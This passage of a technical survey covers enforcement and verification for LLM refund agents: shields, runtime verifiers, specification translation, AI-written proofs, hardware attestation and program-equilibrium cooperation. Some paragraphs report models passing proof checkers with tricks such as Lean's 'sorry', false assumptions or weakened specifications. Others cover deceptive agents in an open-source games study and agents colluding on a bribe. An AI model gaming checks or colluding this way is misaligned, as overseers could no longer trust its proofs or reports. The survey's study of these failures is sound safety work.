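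They therefore also used factored shields, which divide the map into regions and give each region its own shield. Agents switch shields when they cross a border. On four grid maps, agents trained with factored shields and a method called CQ-learning had no collisions and earned about as much reward as agents with a central shield or none. With a different training method, unshielded agents earned more reward than shielded ones in one test but collided more often.

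Later work tried to reduce the communication that shields require. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes dynamic shields, which merge when agents come close to each other. The paper also notes that nobody had yet applied assume-guarantee reasoning to shields, which its own compositional method does.

In the refund system, each claim could serve as a region. R1 and R2 each concern one claim at a time, so a shield for each claim would be enough to enforce them. A daily spending limit can't be divided this way because the payments for all claims draw on the same budget.

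### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against relying on runtime checks. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 customer-service conversations on τ-bench. In some versions of the agent, a verifier checked each proposed action and could send it back for revision. The results section reports that the verifier stopped 94.1% of non-compliant proposals with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, although the introduction describes the 94% as a share of episodes. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule.

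A verifier that catches most violations can still leave many tasks unsafe, because a single missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If a conversation contains ten non-compliant proposals and the verifier independently catches each with 94% probability, it catches all ten only 54% of the time.

Still, the verifier was not what made safe completion rare. The agents had seldom completed tasks safely without it either.

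| Model | Tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier without the policy text | Safe success, verifier with the policy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The agents completed more tasks than this, up to about a quarter in some settings, but they nearly always broke a rule in doing so. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents trying other disallowed routes, and they call this the verifier tax. Sah and colleagues use the term for the extra tokens that verification requires, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many. They attribute the low rate of safe completion mainly to agents failing to find a permitted alternative after a rejection.

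Their own results weaken that explanation somewhat. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected an action but no tool error occurred, only slightly less than the 21.3% they completed when neither problem occurred. Both figures include unsafe successes. The models were poor at the tasks even without rejections, and they rarely followed the rules when they succeeded.

The verifier was also far from formal, since it was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one anyway. This fallback was used in only 28 conversations and barely changed the results, but it meant the design couldn't guarantee compliance even in principle.

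### Blocking an action or finding another

Agent-C had very different results on the same benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, a model even smaller than GLM-4-9B, it completed 42.1% of retail tasks without a violation. Kamath and colleagues compared several kinds of checks on this model.

| Check on Qwen3-8B | Safe success, retail | Safe success, airline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| AgentSpec, rejecting calls | 29.4% | 26.7% |
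| Agent-C, prompting again | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Agent-C, rewriting the call | 42.1% | 39.3% |

Even plain rejection more than doubled safe success here, which is evidence against the view that blocking generally leaves agents stuck. Rewriting the call raised safe success further. Suppose a customer asks about an order, and the agent tries to open it before confirming who the customer is. A simple block leaves the model to work out what to do instead. When Agent-C discards the call and makes the same choice less likely, the model's next most probable call may well be the missing identity check, in which case the agent continues from a permitted action instead of an error.

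This advantage isn't certain. AgentSpec's rules missed some violations, so its lower score reflects weaker enforcement as well as a different response to violations. The comparison between Agent-C's two versions is cleaner, and it showed a gain of only about three to six percentage points. A permitted action can also be useless. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had a slightly higher rate of safe successes than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

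Comparing Agent-C directly with the verifier-tax study is even riskier. The two teams used different simulated customers, limits on conversation length and ways of detecting violations. Even without any checks, Qwen3-8B had a much higher rate of safe success than the models Sah and colleagues tested.

The verifier tax may also shrink as models improve. In Sikaroudi's test of Concordat, enforcing the confirmation rule did not significantly reduce Claude Haiku 5.5's success on airline tasks. That test covered only one rule, but its result differs greatly from the near-total failure of the two small models. Sah and colleagues say that much larger models may behave differently.

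### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues report that nobody has replicated the verifier-tax study. They graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

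The survey also rated the risk of bias in its 38 studies as low in six, moderate in 14 and high in 12, and judged that the other six made no empirical claim to rate. AgentSpec and the verifier-tax study are both in the moderate group. The survey has its own weaknesses. The search took ten days, and a single reviewer chose the studies, although three authors later repeated the search and agreed well on what to include.

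The survey calls runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. There is almost no evidence on whether it works for groups of LLM agents. The tests of AgentSpec, Agent-C and the verifier each involved one agent and at most a simulated customer, so they could not show whether agents that each obey a policy would together break a shared limit. Xavier and colleagues included some team workflows, but they checked the order of steps and not what the agents would do. Researchers have tested shields on groups of agents, but those agents moved around simulated maps and didn't use language models.

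## Writing specifications and finding proofs

Every policy or protocol for the refund agents starts as a sentence in ordinary language. Someone has to translate it into logic and find a proof that the system satisfies the result. Few people can do either, which has kept formal verification rare. AI models have become much better at both since 2024, but a checker can reliably catch their mistakes only in the proofs.

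### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Suppose a developer formalises R1 as "always, payment implies that an approval has occurred":

□(pay → O approve)

The operator O means "now or at some earlier moment". The formula sounds like R1, but it doesn't connect the approval to the claim, so one approval licenses every later payment. The corrected version treats each claim separately, as the automaton for R1 did:

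for every claim c, □(pay(c) → O approve(c))

Both formulas are well-formed, meaning they follow the grammar of the language, and a program can check this instantly. A formula is faithful if it permits the runs people want and forbids the rest. The first formula isn't faithful, because a monitor that enforced it perfectly would still let the shop pay claim 8 when the approver had approved only claim 7.

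The corrected version may not be faithful either. If the approver can withdraw an approval, the formula still permits payment afterwards. It also permits a payment of £300 on a claim the approver accepted for £30. Whether these are mistakes depends on what the shop means by "approved", which the original sentence doesn't specify.

### How well models translate

Planning problems are a useful test of translation because researchers can check some of the answers automatically. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) pairs 145,918 planning problems in PDDL, the standard language for such problems, with English descriptions. A PDDL problem lists objects, the facts that hold at the start, and a goal. A separate domain file defines the possible actions, and a planner searches for a sequence of them that reaches the goal.

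GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the descriptions, and a planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% matched the descriptions. For example, if a description asks for a red block on a blue one and the model writes a goal with the blue block on top, the planner will find a valid plan for building the wrong tower.

Checking correctness takes care because different PDDL problems can describe the same task. With three blocks, the goal "a on b and b on c" already implies that c is on the table, so stating that fact as well doesn't change the task. Planetarium's checker adds all the implied facts to both goals and turns each problem into a graph. It then looks for a pairing of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues made this efficient for three simple domains, including stacking blocks.

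Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, citing correctness rates of 24.8% to 34.2% on one benchmark that are now out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Planetarium's three domains and on harder problems that involve time and quantities. Each model could revise its translation twice, using feedback from a parser, a planner and an LLM critic. The ranges below cover runs with and without a worked example in the prompt.

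| Model | Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | Time and quantities: passed all automatic checks | Time and quantities: exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

Little of the improvement on Planetarium came from the revisions, since Opus 4.7 got 97–98% of the problems right on its first attempt. But each run had only about 60 problems, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5%.

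The low figures in the last column may greatly understate how well the models translated the harder problems, though the study doesn't show by how much. A faithful translation can fail to match the reference exactly, because an exact match requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, apart from the objects' names. In one Planetarium run, all 60 of Opus 4.7's translations were equivalent to the reference, but only 46 matched it exactly.

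Even the Planetarium results come from an easy version of the task. Rosa and colleagues note that most descriptions were already structured much like PDDL, and the models received a correct domain file that supplied the vocabulary. A shop that wants to formalise "refund faulty goods within a reasonable time" has to invent the vocabulary and decide what "faulty" and "reasonable" mean.

### Who checks the translation

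NL2Spec, a 2023 tool, translated requirements into temporal logic, and the correctness of its translations depended on how users clarified what they meant. Many later systems have another language model check the translation or leave it unchecked.

Models cannot yet reliably check whether a translation is faithful. Rosa and colleagues compared their critic's verdicts with their own on 24 translations, and the two agreed on 13, only one more than expected from coin tosses. Three of the 12 translations the critic accepted were unfaithful, and it rejected eight faithful ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

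*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives language models an even larger role. Its system judges whether an agent's finished run followed the user's instructions. A language model splits the instructions into small factual questions, answers those that ordinary code can't, and writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The solver Z3 then checks whether the facts satisfy the requirements.

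In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. FormalJudge correctly finds that the booking is within budget but the dates are wrong. However, its formula for the dates only requires check-in to be on or after the day of arrival, so a hotel booking from 20 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. The formula is well-formed but doesn't faithfully translate the user's rule. The example doesn't reveal this error because the agent's booking breaks both the rule and the formula.

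With Claude Opus 4.5 doing the language work, FormalJudge's accuracy ranged from 64% to 97% across three benchmarks and seven agents, and it beat every alternative method in each test. A plain LLM judge scored between 53% and 74%. However, the reference answers came from a majority vote of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, rather than from people. The scores therefore measure agreement with language models, which may share FormalJudge's misreadings.

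Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the gain to formal proof, because a Python script checks one case while Dafny can cover every input. But here FormalJudge also checks one finished run at a time, so once it has recorded a cost of 750 and a budget of 800, Python and Dafny will give the same answer. Splitting the instructions into small questions probably explains more of the gain. According to Zhou and colleagues, the remaining errors arise mainly when the model breaks up the instructions or extracts the facts, and the solver can't correct these errors.

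In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each plan into a state machine and its goal into temporal logic. A model checker then decided whether the plan reached the goal. They had reliable answers to compare with only for this final verdict.

| Model | Correct verdicts through the model checker | Plans with no verdict | Correct verdicts when the model judged directly |
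|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The first column leaves out plans whose translation the checker couldn't read. If those count as failures, GPT-5's score drops to about 89%, so the formal route was less accurate than asking GPT-5 directly, and it took three times as long. It does produce a translation that someone can inspect. Ramani and colleagues inspected some of GPT-5's translations and found a few that passed verification but didn't fully reflect the plan's intent. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation, especially when there are only two possible verdicts.

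### What proofs used to cost

The seL4 project shows how much work a proof could take before AI. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009, its developers announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and filled some 200,000 lines, which is more work than most organisations could justify for a refund system.

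Language models are well suited to finding proofs because a proof checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. But a model can also pass the checker without proving the intended claim. Lean accepts a statement without proof, with a warning, if the model writes the keyword `sorry` in place of the proof. In Dafny, assuming something false lets the verifier prove anything. A model can also rewrite the specification so that every program satisfies it. Benchmarks have to block all of these tricks before they count a proof as a success.

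### How well models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing a program from a formal specification and proving that the program meets it. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
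| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver, so the model only has to supply hints such as invariants, whereas in Lean the model has to direct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics, and that Verus was harder than Dafny because it is newer and has to handle details such as integer overflow.

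Models have since improved quickly, although the newer tests differ too much to form a single trend. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the nine models of 2025 together solved 25.4%. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 55% on Verina, but it also counts proofs that a program is wrong. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reports that agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of software proofs in Lean. The study did not include the other 400 tasks, so the full benchmark may still be difficult.

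*Vero* (2026) sets a stricter test by evaluating agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on whole software repositories in Lean. The agent writes both the code and the proofs in one mode, and only the proofs in the other. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because easy specifications can inflate a partial score and a missing proof may mean the code is wrong.

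People and models have also completed substantial proofs together. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. It would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be roughly a fourfold speed-up, but nobody measured the time without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight.

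### The lean-zip project

The best-known example of AI-written verified software is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. *who watches the watchers* reports that ten agents built and verified it autonomously, but people were also involved. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project belongs to Kim Morrison, a core Lean developer, and used about 660 Claude Code sessions.

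de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the main theorem. For any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In an earlier talk, de Moura, who is Lean's chief architect, said the code was proved "for every possible input", which overlooks the size limit.

The theorem rules out silent corruption of data in this range, but it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip didn't produce. The code also passed zlib's test suite, which gives some assurance beyond the theorem.

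Someone later attacked lean-zip with Claude and AFL, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the attack found no out-of-bounds reads in the C code that Lean generated, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One, caused by a missing specification, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume to be correct.

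### Is specification now the main bottleneck?

If models could prove nearly anything that people can state, writing specifications would be the main bottleneck. The vericoding benchmark supports this view. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. So roughly a quarter of the sampled successes proved something other than what the benchmark intended. A language model had changed the meaning of many of the faulty Verus specifications when translating them from another language.

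But some proofs are still hard to produce. Most tasks in that benchmark need under 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often when they wrote longer programs. Faster proof-writing doesn't make undecidable problems about coalitions decidable, although a model might find a proof for one particular system. Developers often lack an accurate description of how an LLM agent behaves, so they have nothing to prove theorems about.

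Models have also made specifications easier to write, as the Planetarium results show, but people still have to check the drafts because no program can verify them the way Lean verifies a proof. The main effort has therefore shifted from writing specifications to reading them. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude proved theorems from a technical paper while people compared the Lean statements with the English ones. The company found this much easier than checking the arguments by hand, but it warns that a full cryptographic protocol may require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

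The claim is therefore mostly right for small programs such as the payment agent's ledger code. A current model could probably prove that code correct in an afternoon, and the shop's main risk would be asking it to prove the wrong theorem. The claim is premature for large systems, where finding the proof can still require human insight.

### Testing a specification

Since people have to judge whether a specification is faithful, the most promising remedies give them something easier to judge than a formula. One is to show them short examples of what the formula permits. Suppose there are two claims, 7 and 8, and the only events are approving and paying. Of the 16 possible runs with two events, the faulty version of R1 permits eight:

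- approve 7 or 8, then approve 7 or 8 (four runs)
- approve 7, then pay 7
- approve 8, then pay 8
- approve 7, then pay 8
- approve 8, then pay 7

A shop manager who has never seen temporal logic can tell that the last two are wrong. But short runs don't reveal every error. Paying a claim after the approver has withdrawn approval takes three events, so a shorter run can't show it, and no run can show it if the developer left withdrawals out of the model. Succinct used a simpler aid for experts, a Claude-generated document that showed the Lean code beside the English statements.

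Developers can also ask several people or models to translate the same sentence separately. If one produces the faulty version of R1 and another produces the corrected version, a solver can look for a run that only one version permits. It would return "approve 7, pay 8", and the manager only has to decide whether that run is acceptable. For a fixed number of claims, a program can always determine whether two such formulas are equivalent. The method fails when every translator makes the same mistake, which is likely if they are copies of one model or if the sentence is misleading.

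In mutation tests, developers instead break the program deliberately and check whether it still satisfies the specification. They might change the payment agent so that it pays every claim once the approver has approved any of them. The faulty R1 still holds for this broken program, so R1 must be too weak. A payment agent that never pays anyone satisfies R1 and R2, which shows that the shop also needs a requirement like R3. Replacing lean-zip's compressor and decompressor with functions that just copy their input would show that its main theorem doesn't require compression.

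Mutation tests find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. They also don't detect specifications that are too strict, so developers should check that the specification permits some runs they know to be good.

All this is easier when proofs take little effort to produce. Bursuc and colleagues found that when a specification was weak, models often met it with a trivial program. A developer could therefore test a specification by asking a model for the most trivial program that provably satisfies it. If the result is useless, the specification needs more work. Ordinary tests also help. *AxDafny* (2026) compiled verified solutions to programming problems into Python and ran the problems' original tests on them. If a program has a valid proof but fails the tests, its specification was probably poor.

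None of these checks will catch a faithful specification that relies on a false assumption about the world, such as the assumption that a courier's scan always means the kettle is in the box.

### Owners with conflicting aims

All these remedies require someone who can say which runs are acceptable. If the shop owns every agent, its manager can decide whether "within 30 days" means 30 days from purchase or from delivery. If the buyer owns the customer agent, the shop and the buyer may disagree, and each has a financial reason to prefer its own interpretation.

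When terms are written in English, two parties can agree to "refunds for faulty goods within 30 days" and argue about difficult cases only if they arise. A formal specification has to settle those cases in advance, so the parties have to negotiate them while writing it. Whoever drafts the specification, or chooses the model that translates it, has an advantage. R4 is the hardest of the shop's requirements to settle in advance because it depends on which payments are undeserved. The shop and the buyer of a kettle that broke on day 31 may have very different views on that.

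Separately reasonable specifications can also conflict. Suppose the shop's agent never pays before the buyer returns the kettle, and the buyer's agent never returns a kettle before the shop pays:

- Shop: □(pay(c) → O return(c))
- Buyer: □(return(c) → O pay(c))

Unless payment and return can happen at the same moment, the only runs that satisfy both rules are those with no payment and no return. A solver can find this conflict in a fraction of a second, but it can't decide who should give way. The owners might instead agree on a third party, such as a courier that collects the kettle and then releases the money. They would then have to trust the courier and specify its behaviour too.

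To find such conflicts, someone has to see both specifications, and the owners may not want to share them. The shop has good reason to hide the rules that trigger a fraud check, because a dishonest buyer could use them to avoid one. The buyer may not want to reveal the lowest refund its agent would accept.

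## Proofs between agents with different owners

Suppose the buyer's agent sends the shop a formal proof that it never files two claims for the same kettle. The shop can rely on this proof only if three things are true:

- The program in the proof has this property.
- That program is the one now filing the claim.
- The buyer can't replace it before the deal is finished.

The shop can't inspect the buyer's computer, so it needs other evidence for the last two points. If it owned every agent, it could check both points on its own servers.

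### Evidence about someone else's program

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996, the sender supplies a program with a machine-checkable proof that it has a certain property, and the recipient runs a small proof checker. Finding the proof may take weeks, but checking it is usually quick, and the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. In the original setting, the recipient then ran the program on its own machine, so it knew which program was running. A buyer's agent normally runs on a machine the buyer controls, so the buyer can send the shop one program and run another. The shop could offer to host the agent, but it could then read the agent's memory, including the lowest refund the buyer would accept.

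A digital signature shows that a message's sender holds a particular secret key. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes how Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents that Google announced in 2025, uses signed "Agent Cards" to prevent impersonation. The recipient learns whose agent it is dealing with, but not which program wrote the message.

Hardware attestation connects the message to a program. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical exchange has five steps:

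1. The shop sends a random number, so that the buyer can't reuse an old report.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. The program creates a secret key inside the protected area.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash, the random number and the public counterpart of the new key. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built in.
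5. The shop checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program in the proof.

From then on, a message signed with the new key must have come from the proved program. If the buyer loads a different program, the chip won't give it the key. The buyer can still switch the agent off, so attestation can't ensure that the agent finishes a deal. The shop also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key from the chip, which is a bigger assumption when the chip is in the buyer's house. If the agent calls a language model over the internet, the hash covers the code that makes the call but not the model.

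A cryptographic proof of computation works without a trusted chip. The buyer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the program without revealing it. Each output comes with a proof that the committed program computed it from a given input. To produce the proof, software turns the computation into equations. The shop's checker tests these equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking takes far less work than repeating the computation, and a zero-knowledge version reveals neither the program nor its private inputs.

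If the buyer swaps in a different program, its outputs will fail the check. But the proof doesn't show that the input was true, so a forged receipt can still produce a valid proof. If the program makes random choices, the buyer could also run it repeatedly and send only the answer he likes best, unless the protocol fixes the random numbers in advance.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the shop must still trust |
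|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program has the property | The proof checker and the formal statement of the property |
| Signed identity | The sender holds the owner's key | The owner |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program sent the message | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A particular program computed the output | The cryptography and the input |

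ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding document of the British agency's programme, describes secure hardware as already practical but with weaker guarantees, and "programmable cryptography", which includes proofs of computation, as not yet practical for many applications. Two published figures for language models fit this description, though both date from 2024. Phala, a company that sells secure computing, reported that protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chips slowed most language model queries by less than 7%. zkLLM's developers needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which would otherwise take about a second. A shop might pay for secure hardware to protect ordinary refunds, but it probably wouldn't wait 15 minutes to approve a £30 claim.

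Even perfect attestation of a language model would only show which model is running. Nobody can currently prove that such a model is honest, so the proof has to cover the ordinary code around it, such as a check that blocks a second claim with the same serial number.

### A standoff that readable programs can resolve

Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to cooperate where they otherwise would not. In the earlier standoff over the kettle, neither the shop nor the buyer would go first. If they instead decide at the same moment, the shop whether to pay and the buyer whether to post the kettle, they can face a prisoner's dilemma. It is shown here with the payoffs used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with the shop's payoff first.

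| | Buyer posts the kettle | Buyer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Shop doesn't pay | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Paying or posting counts as cooperating, and the alternative counts as defecting. Whatever the other side does, defecting raises a side's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If both defect, each gets 1, but each would get 2 if both cooperated.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each owner submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, each program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. An owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1.

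Critch points out that programs that cooperate only with identical copies of themselves will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Agents from different suppliers would therefore almost never cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues add in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a list of approved programs would only partly help, because someone would have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

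A program could instead simulate the other program to predict what it will do. But if both do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever acts.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

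Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome in a version of this case, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The reason is Löb's theorem. Let □p mean "p has a proof". The theorem states that if a formal system can prove □p → p ("if p has a proof, then p is true"), then it can prove p itself. For example, a system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. This is surprising because □p → p seems to say only that proofs can be trusted.

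The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then p". Logicians can construct such a sentence for any p. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the system can prove "if ψ has a proof, then p", and it can also prove that ψ has a proof, so it can prove p. By assumption, p is true if it has a proof. So if ψ has a proof, then p is true. This conditional is equivalent to ψ, so the argument proves ψ, and p follows.

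For the FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. From the programs' code, the system can prove □A → B and □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of A ∧ B also yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
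4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove A ∧ B.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. The argument depends on what the programs do rather than how their code is written, so they can be written in different languages and even use somewhat different proof systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. A shop that used PrudentBot would keep its money whenever a buyer's agent was certain to return the kettle, which most buyers would not want.

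These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch extended them to a FairBot that considers only proofs shorter than k characters. His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) for each limit k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. So two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits are unequal, and defect if the limits are too small for either to complete a proof.

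A finite search can still take too long to run. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, so trying them in order is impractical. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, expect similar results to hold for provers that search more cleverly, but the programs must still be simple enough to reason about.

### Cooperation by simulation

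In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way for a program to simulate its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it, the program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

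When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating the other. The program that simulated it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 program runs on average. But the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

This method suits neural networks because it only requires running them. But with three players, each program must simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep every simulation goes. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

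Simulating an LLM agent properly would require its model, its prompt and its stored memory of the case, and few owners would share all three.

### What can still go wrong

Even with readable programs, the owners still have to bargain over which ones to submit, because many deals are possible. A tough negotiator may get the better deal. Tennenholtz proved that an equilibrium exists for every combination of average payoffs that independent players can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. That minimum is 1 in the game above. In one equilibrium, the shop always pays and the buyer keeps the kettle 40% of the time, which gives the shop 1.2 and the buyer 2.4. In another, both always defect.

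Small differences in design can also reverse the outcome. Critch and colleagues define an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If two of these agents meet, a proof of mutual defection would make both defect, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. With large enough search limits, they find it and defect, whereas two FairBots cooperate even though FairBot defects by default. If the limit is only ten characters, Critch's agent can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates with that program and gets nothing.

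An opponent who can read the code can look for mistakes like these before choosing a program. In practice, reading code hasn't always helped. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played randomly.

Sharing a program can also reveal its owner's private information. If the buyer's program contains the lowest refund it will accept, the shop can read it. Letting the shop run the program without seeing the code doesn't help much. If the minimum is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 128, the shop can find it with seven trial offers, since each one can halve the remaining range. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the program has an agreed property without revealing the code, but the programs above need to examine or run each other.

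FairBot also defects whenever it can't find a proof, which would usually happen if its opponent were a large neural network. Two owners could avoid this by letting ordinary code make the final decision, such as code that releases the refund after a courier's scan.

Reliable cooperation can also harm others. A dishonest buyer's agent and the shop's approver could use the same methods to make a bribe dependable, which would help them carry out frauds that they have the power to force together. ARIA lists collusion against humans among the risks of teaching agents cryptography.

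### Language models that read each other's strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict cooperation from code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and removed comments, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but even 99% accuracy would not prove that a particular program will cooperate.

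The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one. Each program could also read the other's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not gain much over their opponents. In a simulation where successful types become more common, there were stable populations of honest agents and of deceptive ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

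These results are weak evidence that readable code itself leads to cooperation, because players in a repeated game can cooperate without seeing any code, by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The programs also read their opponents' code most in the first match and relied on it much less later. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification and leave open whether model-written programs could have machine-checkable safety proofs.

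Glass replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player sees the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and works out what the first player's strategy requires. Of nine strategies, "share if and only if the other would share with me" did best and "always take" came last. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. Claude judged that they should share, whereas for FairBot the answer follows from Löb's theorem.

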